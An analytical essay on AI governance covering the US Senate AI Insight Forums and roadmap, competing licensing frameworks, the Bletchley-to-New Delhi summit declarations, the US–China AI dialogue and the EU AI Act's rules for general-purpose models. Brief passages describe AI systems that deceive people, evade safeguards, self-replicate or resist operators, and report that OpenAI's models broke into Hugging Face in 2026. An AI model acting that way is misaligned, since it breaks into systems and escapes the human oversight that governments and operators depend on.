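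Schumer's office published the speech as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* (Senate Democrats). It consisted largely of questions, such as how much the government should spend and how to balance private AI systems against open ones. When Schumer did state an aim, he left others to work out how to achieve it. He wanted companies to explain their systems' answers to users, but he said that forcing them to reveal their intellectual property would stifle innovation, and he hoped that experts and companies would find a fair solution.

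Schumer was more definite about the procedure. In an ordinary hearing, members get five minutes each to ask about whatever they like, and he thought AI would have changed by the time Congress had learned enough that way. He said the forums would do "years of work in a matter of months". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he expected the framework to lead to federal policy within months. But he also said the committees would remain the "key drivers" of legislation, and the week before he had asked their chairs to look for areas where the parties could work together. The Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young ran the project with him.

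### The nine forums

The first forum took place on 13 September 2023. The four senators' later roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists 31 guests. The Hill reported a panel of 22, so some of the 31 probably came with a colleague. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Those from outside the industry included the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and of the Writers Guild, as well as civil rights leaders and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley.

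More than 60 senators attended. Despite the show of hands for a government role, The Hill reported no clear consensus on how to regulate AI or which agency should do it. Three participants took different positions, all compatible with a government role. Musk called for a federal department of AI, according to ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023). In prepared remarks, Zuckerberg argued that American companies should set the standard, working with the government. Another participant asked for $32 billion for innovation, as Schumer recalled in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* of his remarks outside the room.

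Senators left the forum with different timetables. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that legislation could get done within a year, while Rounds, one of the hosts, warned that Congress wasn't ready (Axios, *CEOs tell senators*, 2023). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators had to sit and listen without questioning the executives. Hawley refused to attend what he called "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, 2023). Their complaint had some merit, because at a public hearing a senator can ask an executive which rule the company would accept and hold the company to the answer later. The closed format may have encouraged candour, as the hosts intended, but it left no public record of such answers.

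The remaining forums covered subjects including jobs, elections, copyright and national security. In late November Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the participants had disagreed about the role of government. The format may partly explain this, since the senators acted as moderators and the forums ended without a vote on any measure.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists only two senators who joined the four hosts for any part of it, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, although congressional staff helped fill the room. Five joined the hosts for the session on national security the same day. A large majority of the Senate had attended the September forum with the famous executives, but very few came to the only one devoted to the catastrophic risks many of them had been talking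 about.

Schumer opened that meeting by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state two probabilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One was "p(doom)", the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, and the other was "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how advanced AI could escape control, gave a p(doom) of at least 10% but saw little use in an exact figure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, saying that doom was "a decision problem" because what people decide will determine what happens.

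Russell told Miller that a number of guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the guests with a financial interest in AI. Russell wasn't neutral either, since he was a leading signatory of a petition for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Still, the exchange shows why it is difficult for legislators to have experts settle the matter, since the senators heard estimates from zero to well into double digits and had no way to tell which were right. The guests spent the second hour on ways to reduce the risks, and some told Miller they would have liked more time.

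### What the roadmap recommended

The working group of four senators published its roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its firmest recommendation was that Congress should raise spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, and Schumer had heard the same sum at the first forum.

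The senators named agencies and programmes to fund, including the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government. They asked for emergency spending to close the gap in the meantime, and urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared access to computing power and data.

They were much less definite about rules for companies. They asked committees to "consider whether there is a need" for new or clearer liability standards, and to consider a coherent approach to transparency that wouldn't "inhibit innovation". They did support a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", but when the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had such a bill, Schumer declined to endorse it, according to Axios.

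The roadmap's passages on catastrophic risk mostly set work for other people:

- **Testing before release.** Committees should work out which circumstances would justify making it compulsory. Meanwhile the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards.
- **A risk regime.** Committees should consider rules based on what a model can do, with substitute measures where tests can't yet show this directly.
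- **AGI.** Committees should define it better, estimate how likely it is and how large the risks would be, and then develop a policy.
- **Biological weapons.** The senators accepted that AI could increase the danger, and referred committees to the recommendations of two national commissions.
- **Models in an adversary's hands.** Committees should develop a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear secrets.

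There is a reasonable case for this order. A law that makes testing compulsory has to specify which models and which tests, and in 2024 there was no settled method for measuring dangerous capabilities. But the forums were supposed to produce that kind of answer within months. Five months after the last forum, the working group asked the committees to start work on the question.

### Two stricter plans

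The working group could have recommended either of two more specific plans. Blumenthal and Hawley had released theirs, a one-page framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, on 8 September 2023, five days before the first forum. The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a licence, and people harmed by AI could sue.

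On 16 April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the working group a much narrower plan, which addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Under the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the rules would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. The model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for work in one of four dangerous fields, such as bioengineering.

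The four senators wanted oversight to begin before a model existed. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would check the identities of big customers and report them. The developer would notify the overseer before training began, protect the model from theft, and obtain a licence before release. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might be released as open source and a riskier one only to vetted customers.

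| Measure | Blumenthal–Hawley | Romney–Reed–Moran–King | The roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models like GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Future models above 10^26 operations that also meet a test of purpose | Undecided; the regime should depend on capabilities |
| Licensing | Yes, through registration | Yes, before release | Not proposed |
| Who applies the rules | A new independent body, with a possible role for state attorneys general | Four options, from the Commerce Department to a new agency | Existing committees to consider |
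| Testing before release | A condition of the licence | An evaluation of safeguards against the four threats | Voluntary for now |
| Liability | Enforcement by the new body, and private lawsuits | None | Committees to consider whether the law needs changing |
| Transparency | Disclosure to users, and a public database of models and incidents | Reports to the overseer | Committees to consider legislation |
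| Chips and computing power | Export controls and sanctions | Sellers report large purchases and vet customers | Committees to study new powers and security features on chips |
| Research funding | None | None | At least $32 billion a year |

Both plans called for licensing, but they covered different systems. Blumenthal and Hawley would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale, and a police force's facial recognition software. Romney and his colleagues would have covered neither, because their rules applied only to models that *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, described as "still yet to be developed". They also hadn't chosen an overseer. One option was a committee of existing agencies, modelled on the one that reviews foreign investment in American companies, which would be very different from an independent body with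 its own power to audit.

Both plans did little for officials who mainly feared loss of control. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI praised the senators for addressing extreme risks but asked them to cover systems that cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them. Under the senators' framework, the licensing evaluation could consider only safeguards against the four weapons-related threats. A model with good safeguards against misuse could therefore pass even if it tended to resist its operators.

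Neither plan was a finished bill. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but the bill he and Hawley introduced in 2025 left Congress to decide on licensing later. Romney called his group's plan "a starting point for discussion". The group had asked for public comments by 17 May 2024, two days after the roadmap came out.

At least ten senators, including Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, had by then supported a federal AI agency or some form of licensing. Others may have agreed without saying so, but a bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

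### Objections from both sides

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, had opposed this kind of legislation from the start. After a classified briefing for all senators in July 2023, he told Fox News that Democrats wanted rules so stringent that they would stifle American innovation and let China take the lead. In a September letter quoted by Time, he criticised the European Union's "heavy-handed regulation". Before he had seen the roadmap, he said he was "very confident it will be aimed in the wrong direction". Axios reported that he also accused Democrats in general of a heavy-handed approach.

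Cruz's charge was wrong about the roadmap, which would have imposed no immediate duty on any AI company and had two Republicans among its four sponsors. The charge fits the Blumenthal–Hawley framework much better. But Cruz may have been anticipating the bills that committees would write after the roadmap invited them to consider liability and compulsory testing.

Alondra Nelson, who had helped design the Biden administration's AI policy, called the roadmap "striking for its lack of vision". She listed bills the senators had left out, including the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess automated decisions for harms such as bias. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the campaign group Fight for the Future criticised the roadmap's vague language on discrimination in housing and jobs. Their criticism fits the text better than Cruz's. The roadmap mainly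 proposed enforcing existing laws against discrimination, and the senators acknowledged that "black box" systems make it hard to tell whether a company is obeying those laws.

The sponsors argued in their defence that committees had to write the bills. Schumer had said so in June 2023, and after the last forums Rounds told reporters, "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in". The roadmap added that AI doesn't fall within any single committee's jurisdiction. This accurately describes how the Senate works, and senators who bypass a committee chair tend to antagonize someone whose support they need. But split jurisdiction also meant that no one committee was responsible for producing a law. A plan like Blumenthal and Hawley's covered courts, trade and consumer protection, so several chairs would have had to cooperate in an election year.

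Schumer hoped to avoid some of this by putting AI provisions into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. He also planned to work with Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who wanted to avoid anything like the European Union's approach.

### The House task force and what became law

The House had its own task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The members advised Congress to legislate in small steps and to rely on the agencies that already supervised each industry. This was closer to what IBM had requested in May 2023 than to the licensing agency Altman had proposed.

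That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law that required frontier AI developers to obtain a licence, test a model or publish a safety plan. The defence act passed in December 2024, but its AI provisions mainly concerned the military's use of AI. A law enacted in May 2025 addressed one subject on the roadmap's list by banning the publication of intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated.

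Congress hadn't passed the CREATE AI Act or provided the $32 billion either. The working group had backed both, and neither would have burdened AI companies, so a dispute over regulation can't fully explain why they failed. The cost and the short election-year calendar probably mattered too.

Schumer then lost his majority in the 2024 elections, and Cruz took over the Commerce Committee. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had told reporters after the first forum that Congress shouldn't repeat the mistake it made with social media, which was to let "the techies figure it out" and fix it later. In July 2026 he was still proposing new AI bills, in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

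## Agreements between governments, from Bletchley Park in 2023 to the US–China dialogue of 2026

While the Senate was holding its forums, the British government invited other governments to Bletchley Park, outside London, for the first of four international summits on AI. Each summit ended with a declaration that imposes no binding duty on governments or companies. The number of signatories grew from 29 in 2023 to 92 in 2026. Governments described severe risks in most detail in the 2024 declaration and left them out of the next two.

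### The four declarations

The first text is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents from the second summit. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi one.

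| Summit | Who signed | Severe risk in the text | What the signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU. New Zealand joined in 2024 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional | To cooperate on research and build their own policies, which "may differ" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers). China signed neither text | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | To identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals hoped for before the Paris summit |
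| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, including China and India, with the EU and the African Union Commission. The US and UK did not sign | None. The one named danger is to "information integrity" | To keep working on transparency and hold further talks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, including the US, UK, China and Russia, with the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None. The nearest phrase is "potential security aspects" | Nothing specific. The signatories "take note" of voluntary schemes |

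### Why the United States and China both signed at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration was strongly worded for a document that both the United States and China accepted. The signatories named catastrophic harm and "unintended issues of control" as risks, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

China and the United States could both sign because the declaration let each government choose its own measures. They promised to build "respective risk-based policies" and recognised that these might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in the passages on cooperation and rules. China could therefore keep its controls on what chatbots may write, and the United States could continue to rely on promises from companies.

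The choice of subjects probably helped too. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank notes that the talks on cybersecurity seemed to be limited to threats from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. In Washington, much of the worry about AI and cybersecurity was about China itself, including the theft of American companies' research, so a discussion of hacking by governments would have set the United States and China, two of the most important guests, against each other. The delegates also regarded the systems of the time as "relatively easily controlled", so none of them had to propose restricting a product already on sale.

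On the second day a smaller group discussed testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records an understanding between ten countries, the EU and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China had joined the general statement about danger but not this more practical one, and it isn't clear whether China declined or the hosts didn't ask. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

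Some officials at Bletchley objected to the emphasis on catastrophe. In a speech at the American embassy on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether it is not "existential" for an old person to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Many civil society groups made the same complaint at the British Library, where they met because they had not been invited to the summit.

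### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. Thirty countries, the UN and the EU have representatives on the project, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".

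In the interim edition, from May 2024, the experts disagreed about what AI could already do, how fast it would improve, and how likely it was to cause mass unemployment, help terrorists or escape human control. They did agree that policymakers should prioritize understanding AI better. Ministers could cite the dangers in the report to argue for rules, or the disagreement to argue for waiting. A scientific panel can't decide for them whether to act on incomplete evidence, because that is a political judgment.

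### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

In Seoul, the ministers described two kinds of severe risk. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

They also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which such risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. Suppose governments agreed that no developer should release a model able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, unless its safeguards reliably blocked that help. Before a regulator could apply the rule, governments would have to agree on how to test for the ability, how much help counts, and how often a safeguard may fail. Agreeing on these details is much harder than agreeing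 that chemical weapons are bad.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would develop proposals over the coming months. The ministers' statement expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, so they could have kept their promise without adopting any risk thresholds. China attended the ministers' session but didn't join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

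The summits never produced the thresholds. The Paris signatories praised the Seoul summit for its part in international cooperation on safety, but they didn't set any thresholds or define any dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi signatories didn't mention the subject.

Some countries have since set thresholds of a different kind. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that South Korea's rules use roughly 10^26 training operations as a reference point, along with a model's capabilities and impact. It says that a Chinese standards committee has a special tier for systems near the same figure.

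These compute thresholds identify models that warrant closer examination, but they don't define which findings would be unacceptable, as the Seoul thresholds would have. Those who have tied extra precautions to dangerous capabilities have often been companies. For example, G42, a technology firm in the United Arab Emirates, increases scrutiny of its models as their capabilities pass set levels.

### Paris and the retreat from safety

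France, the next host, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards. Organisations that wanted to present security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around Paris, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room at the summit.

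The British government said it wouldn't sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough to address harder questions of national security. The second complaint was fair, since the phrase "national security" doesn't appear in the statement.

Vice President J.D. Vance's speech is the best guide to why the United States did not sign the statement. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he said, and he attacked countries that wanted to impose burdensome rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the statement's wording on diversity and inclusion was also a reason. The Times had reported that the United States wanted the statement to leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. If so, only existential risk was left out. The final text refers several times to the UN and calls for an international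 discussion of AI and the environment.

Britain had therefore asked for more on security, and the United States for less regulation. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also signed at Bletchley, are missing from the Paris list too.

A year later, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has a section on secure AI but doesn't mention national security either. Its signatories respect "national sovereignty" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", so the US endorsement is consistent with Vance's objection to burdensome rules. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its stated reason for refusing to sign in Paris. Perhaps Britain had decided that a vague text was worth signing, or perhaps its decision in Paris was partly influenced by Washington's.

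Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two organisations had signed the New Delhi text when it came out, so four more countries signed later. The number of signatories is weak evidence of political commitment, because signing required almost nothing of a government.

Kraus (2025) argues in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Paris was part of a wider change. In 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves, but its June 2025 statement on AI didn't contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name, and additionally tasked it with guarding American technology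 against burdensome foreign regulation.

Kraus attributes much of this to the Trump administration, which tends to see "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy or for European restrictions on American companies. But he doesn't think Trump explains all of it. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect, and had turned against strict European rules for general-purpose models by late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. Kraus also points to competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable.

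Kraus makes a strong case about tone but a weaker one about catastrophic risk, because "safety" covered several different things. The British institute gave up its work on bias and free speech, but Kraus himself notes that several of the institutes were still testing models for threats together. Someone who mainly fears biological weapons might think that a better use of the institute's time. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a similar separation, arguing that governments should handle the security risks of the most advanced models through dedicated channels, since this would need fewer rules across society and be easier for Washington to accept. This doesn't excuse the G7 statement, which also left out AI-assisted biological attacks.

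### What Chinese and American officials have said about extreme risk

China kept signing the broad declarations, at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, which raises the question of how seriously its officials take the dangers. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from China and the United States. They searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then picked further terms from the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment" (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend). They prioritized statements by government officials and by senior scientists likely to advise them, and followed a similar procedure for the United States.

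The paper includes only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and it describes this selection as subjective. It can therefore show that important people in each country have voiced these fears, but not how common the fears are. A researcher who looked only for officials who dismiss the risk could probably fill a similar paper.

The strongest Chinese warnings in the collection are from scientists. Researchers at Peking University wrote that if AI underwent an "intelligence explosion", rapidly becoming far more intelligent, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". The clearest official statement is from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In a set of security requirements, it tells AI service providers to be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

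The same TC260 document lists content that "violates core Socialist values" among the main security risks of AI. Providers must suspend a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row, or five times in a day. For Chinese officials, AI security includes preventing both loss of control and political dissent. An American official who agrees with a Chinese one that AI must be "secure" may have only the first in mind.

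Three of the five American quotations on safety are from members of Congress, including Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who said that Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Four of the seven Chinese quotations are from scientists. The other three are from TC260, and two of those are about forbidden content. The collection is therefore better evidence of Chinese scientists' views than of Chinese ministers' views.

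The two countries differed more clearly over who should manage the risks. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government supported discussions on setting up an international institution under the United Nations, and called for AI to be shared on open-source terms. A 2024 US Senate bill instead proposed an alliance of "like-minded countries", and the international network of AI safety institutes, formed that year, did not include China.

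The United States and China still disagree about how countries should work together on AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At a summit of Pacific economies in November, chaired by Xi, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation".

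### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions, and their officials held talks on AI in Geneva. In May 2026, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Xi visited Washington that September, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The two governments announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. The ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI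 Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are limited to AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's State Council kept using "AI". Neither side's wording, as quoted, defines an incident, which matters more than the difference in terms.

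In November, Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue's purpose, quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would be an advance on Bletchley, where China took no part in the agreement on testing. But it was an American official's expectation, and exchanging advice doesn't oblige either government to test anything.

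The two governments had scheduled the next exchange for November, but it isn't clear whether it took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

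China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi's remarks in more general terms. Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording is uncontroversial and doesn't commit either country's military to anything. Bessent's version is more specific, but an officer who approves every strike a computer recommends, after looking at each for two seconds, is still arguably "involved" in the decision.

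The countries' rivalry over chips continued throughout. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new US rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said the year's three summits had achieved Xi's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

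### Whether the major powers agree

The GCSP article claims that, despite this rivalry, the major powers are coming to agree on four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks on essential systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. It also finds that governments are moving towards similar tools, such as compute thresholds, tests before release and prompt reports of serious incidents.

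The claim is most convincing for weapons. No government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, and the Bletchley signatories, the Seoul ministers and Bessent have all named this kind of misuse. Agreement on loss of control is weaker. The article places it under a heading about "risks nobody disputes" but then calls it the most debated of the four. Some of the article's examples of what countries require also come from particular organisations. The Chinese rule that developers must test for extreme risks before release comes from a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, and the Emirati example comes from G42.

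Similar tools are not a shared measure either. South Korea's rules are law, while the American testing scheme the article cites is voluntary. If an American company skipped a test, neither China nor any joint body could do anything about it. The closest thing to a binding international agreement is the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The United States was among the first to sign it, in 2024, but Kraus notes that it sought exemptions for private companies, which build nearly all American frontier models.

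After four summits and three meetings between Trump and Xi, the United States and China have not agreed on any binding measure on frontier AI, partly because they disagree about who should have authority. China has supported a UN institution, while Trump rejects international regulation altogether. Each also has reason to fear that the other would cheat, and the United States is trying to slow China's AI industry while asking China to cooperate.

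One reply is that governments need a shared understanding of a danger before they can agree on a rule about it. According to the GCSP article, international rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps, and the larger systems came later. On this view, it's unreasonable to criticize the Bletchley declaration for not being a treaty.

This is right about the order of events, but a shared description of the risks clearly isn't enough. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries had a fairly precise description of two severe risks and a date for the next step. By that date the host had changed the summit's focus, and by 2026 the declarations no longer contained the description. The small steps didn't add up because the summits didn't build on one another.

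The incident channel may be a better test because it is narrow and needs no new regulator. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese platform in July 2026, American officials would have had to decide whether to warn Beijing, how soon, and how much to reveal about an American company's most advanced system. To settle those questions in advance, they would have to agree with China on which events count as incidents. That would require a shared understanding of the risk.

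## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union signed all four summit declarations and in the same years passed a law that binds AI companies. Under the AI Act, anyone who offers a highly capable general-purpose model in Europe must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales. Six months before the EU adopted the law in May 2024, its three largest countries opposed binding rules for these models.

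### The dispute of November 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, policymakers decided to cover the underlying models only after ChatGPT was released in 2022.

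Parliament wanted binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models because other companies build products on them. The main argument was that only the developer can fix some faults. For example, a small company that builds a tool for doctors on GPT-4 can test its own tool, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data or retrain the model. If the law covered only uses, the small company would be responsible for defects that only OpenAI could find.

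In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this. They wanted codes of conduct without an initial system of penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that "mandatory self-regulation" meant companies would choose whether to sign, and the rules would bind those that did. Developers would also have to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of their models.

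The three governments argued in the paper, as quoted by TechInformed, that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". IBM had made much the same case to the US Senate that May. The governments also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law.

They also had commercial reasons. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI and pressed for lighter rules. A start-up has fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for compliance than Google does. But the three governments wanted the codes to cover small providers too, arguing that customers might trust European companies less if they were exempt. That makes the paper harder to dismiss as protectionism, although a code without penalties wouldn't have burdened Mistral much.

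The argument that risk lies in the application works well for a hiring tool, which is harmless until an employer uses it, but badly for loss of control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face when no customer had applied them to anything. The objection to untested norms was stronger, because there was still no settled way to measure dangerous capabilities.

### What the negotiators agreed

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It included the binding duties Parliament wanted, and gave the three governments a code only as a way to comply with those duties rather than a substitute for them.

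Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, have further duties, even if the models are open-source. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

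*Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, for example to lower it as algorithms improve.

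The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such models at tens of millions of euros each and noted that only a handful of companies made them. The threshold therefore spared most European start-ups the heavier duties, which addressed much of the French and German concern.

The negotiators left the details to a code of practice. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a provider can rely on the code to show that it complies. One that doesn't follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

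| Question | What the Act settled | What it postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Are the duties binding? | Yes, with fines | Duties began in August 2025 and fines only in August 2026 |
| Which models carry the heavier duties? | Those above 10^25 operations, by presumption | Any change to the threshold |
| What must a developer do? | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Which tests, and how thorough |
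| How much risk is too much? | Nothing specific | Left to the code, and then largely to each developer |
| Who enforces the rules? | The Commission, through its AI Office | How many specialists the office would have |
| Do the rules cover tests before release? | An exemption for research and testing, beside a duty to address risks from development | Which of the two applies when a test goes wrong |

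Ministers in Seoul tried to define unacceptable risk but never finished. The EU's negotiators could pass a law without defining it because they had created a body to keep working on the definition and given it the power to impose fines.

### Why a deal was possible

It helped that the bill already existed. By November 2023 the institutions had spent two and a half years on it, and most of its articles did not concern foundation models. A government that blocked the model rules risked losing the rest of the law, which it may have wanted. Negotiators could also concede on one subject in return for gains on another. In the same talks, governments won wider exceptions for police use of facial recognition than Parliament had wanted.

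The European Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and new members with different priorities would have inherited an unfinished bill. The American senators had no bill close to completion, so the US election that year only left them less time to work on one.

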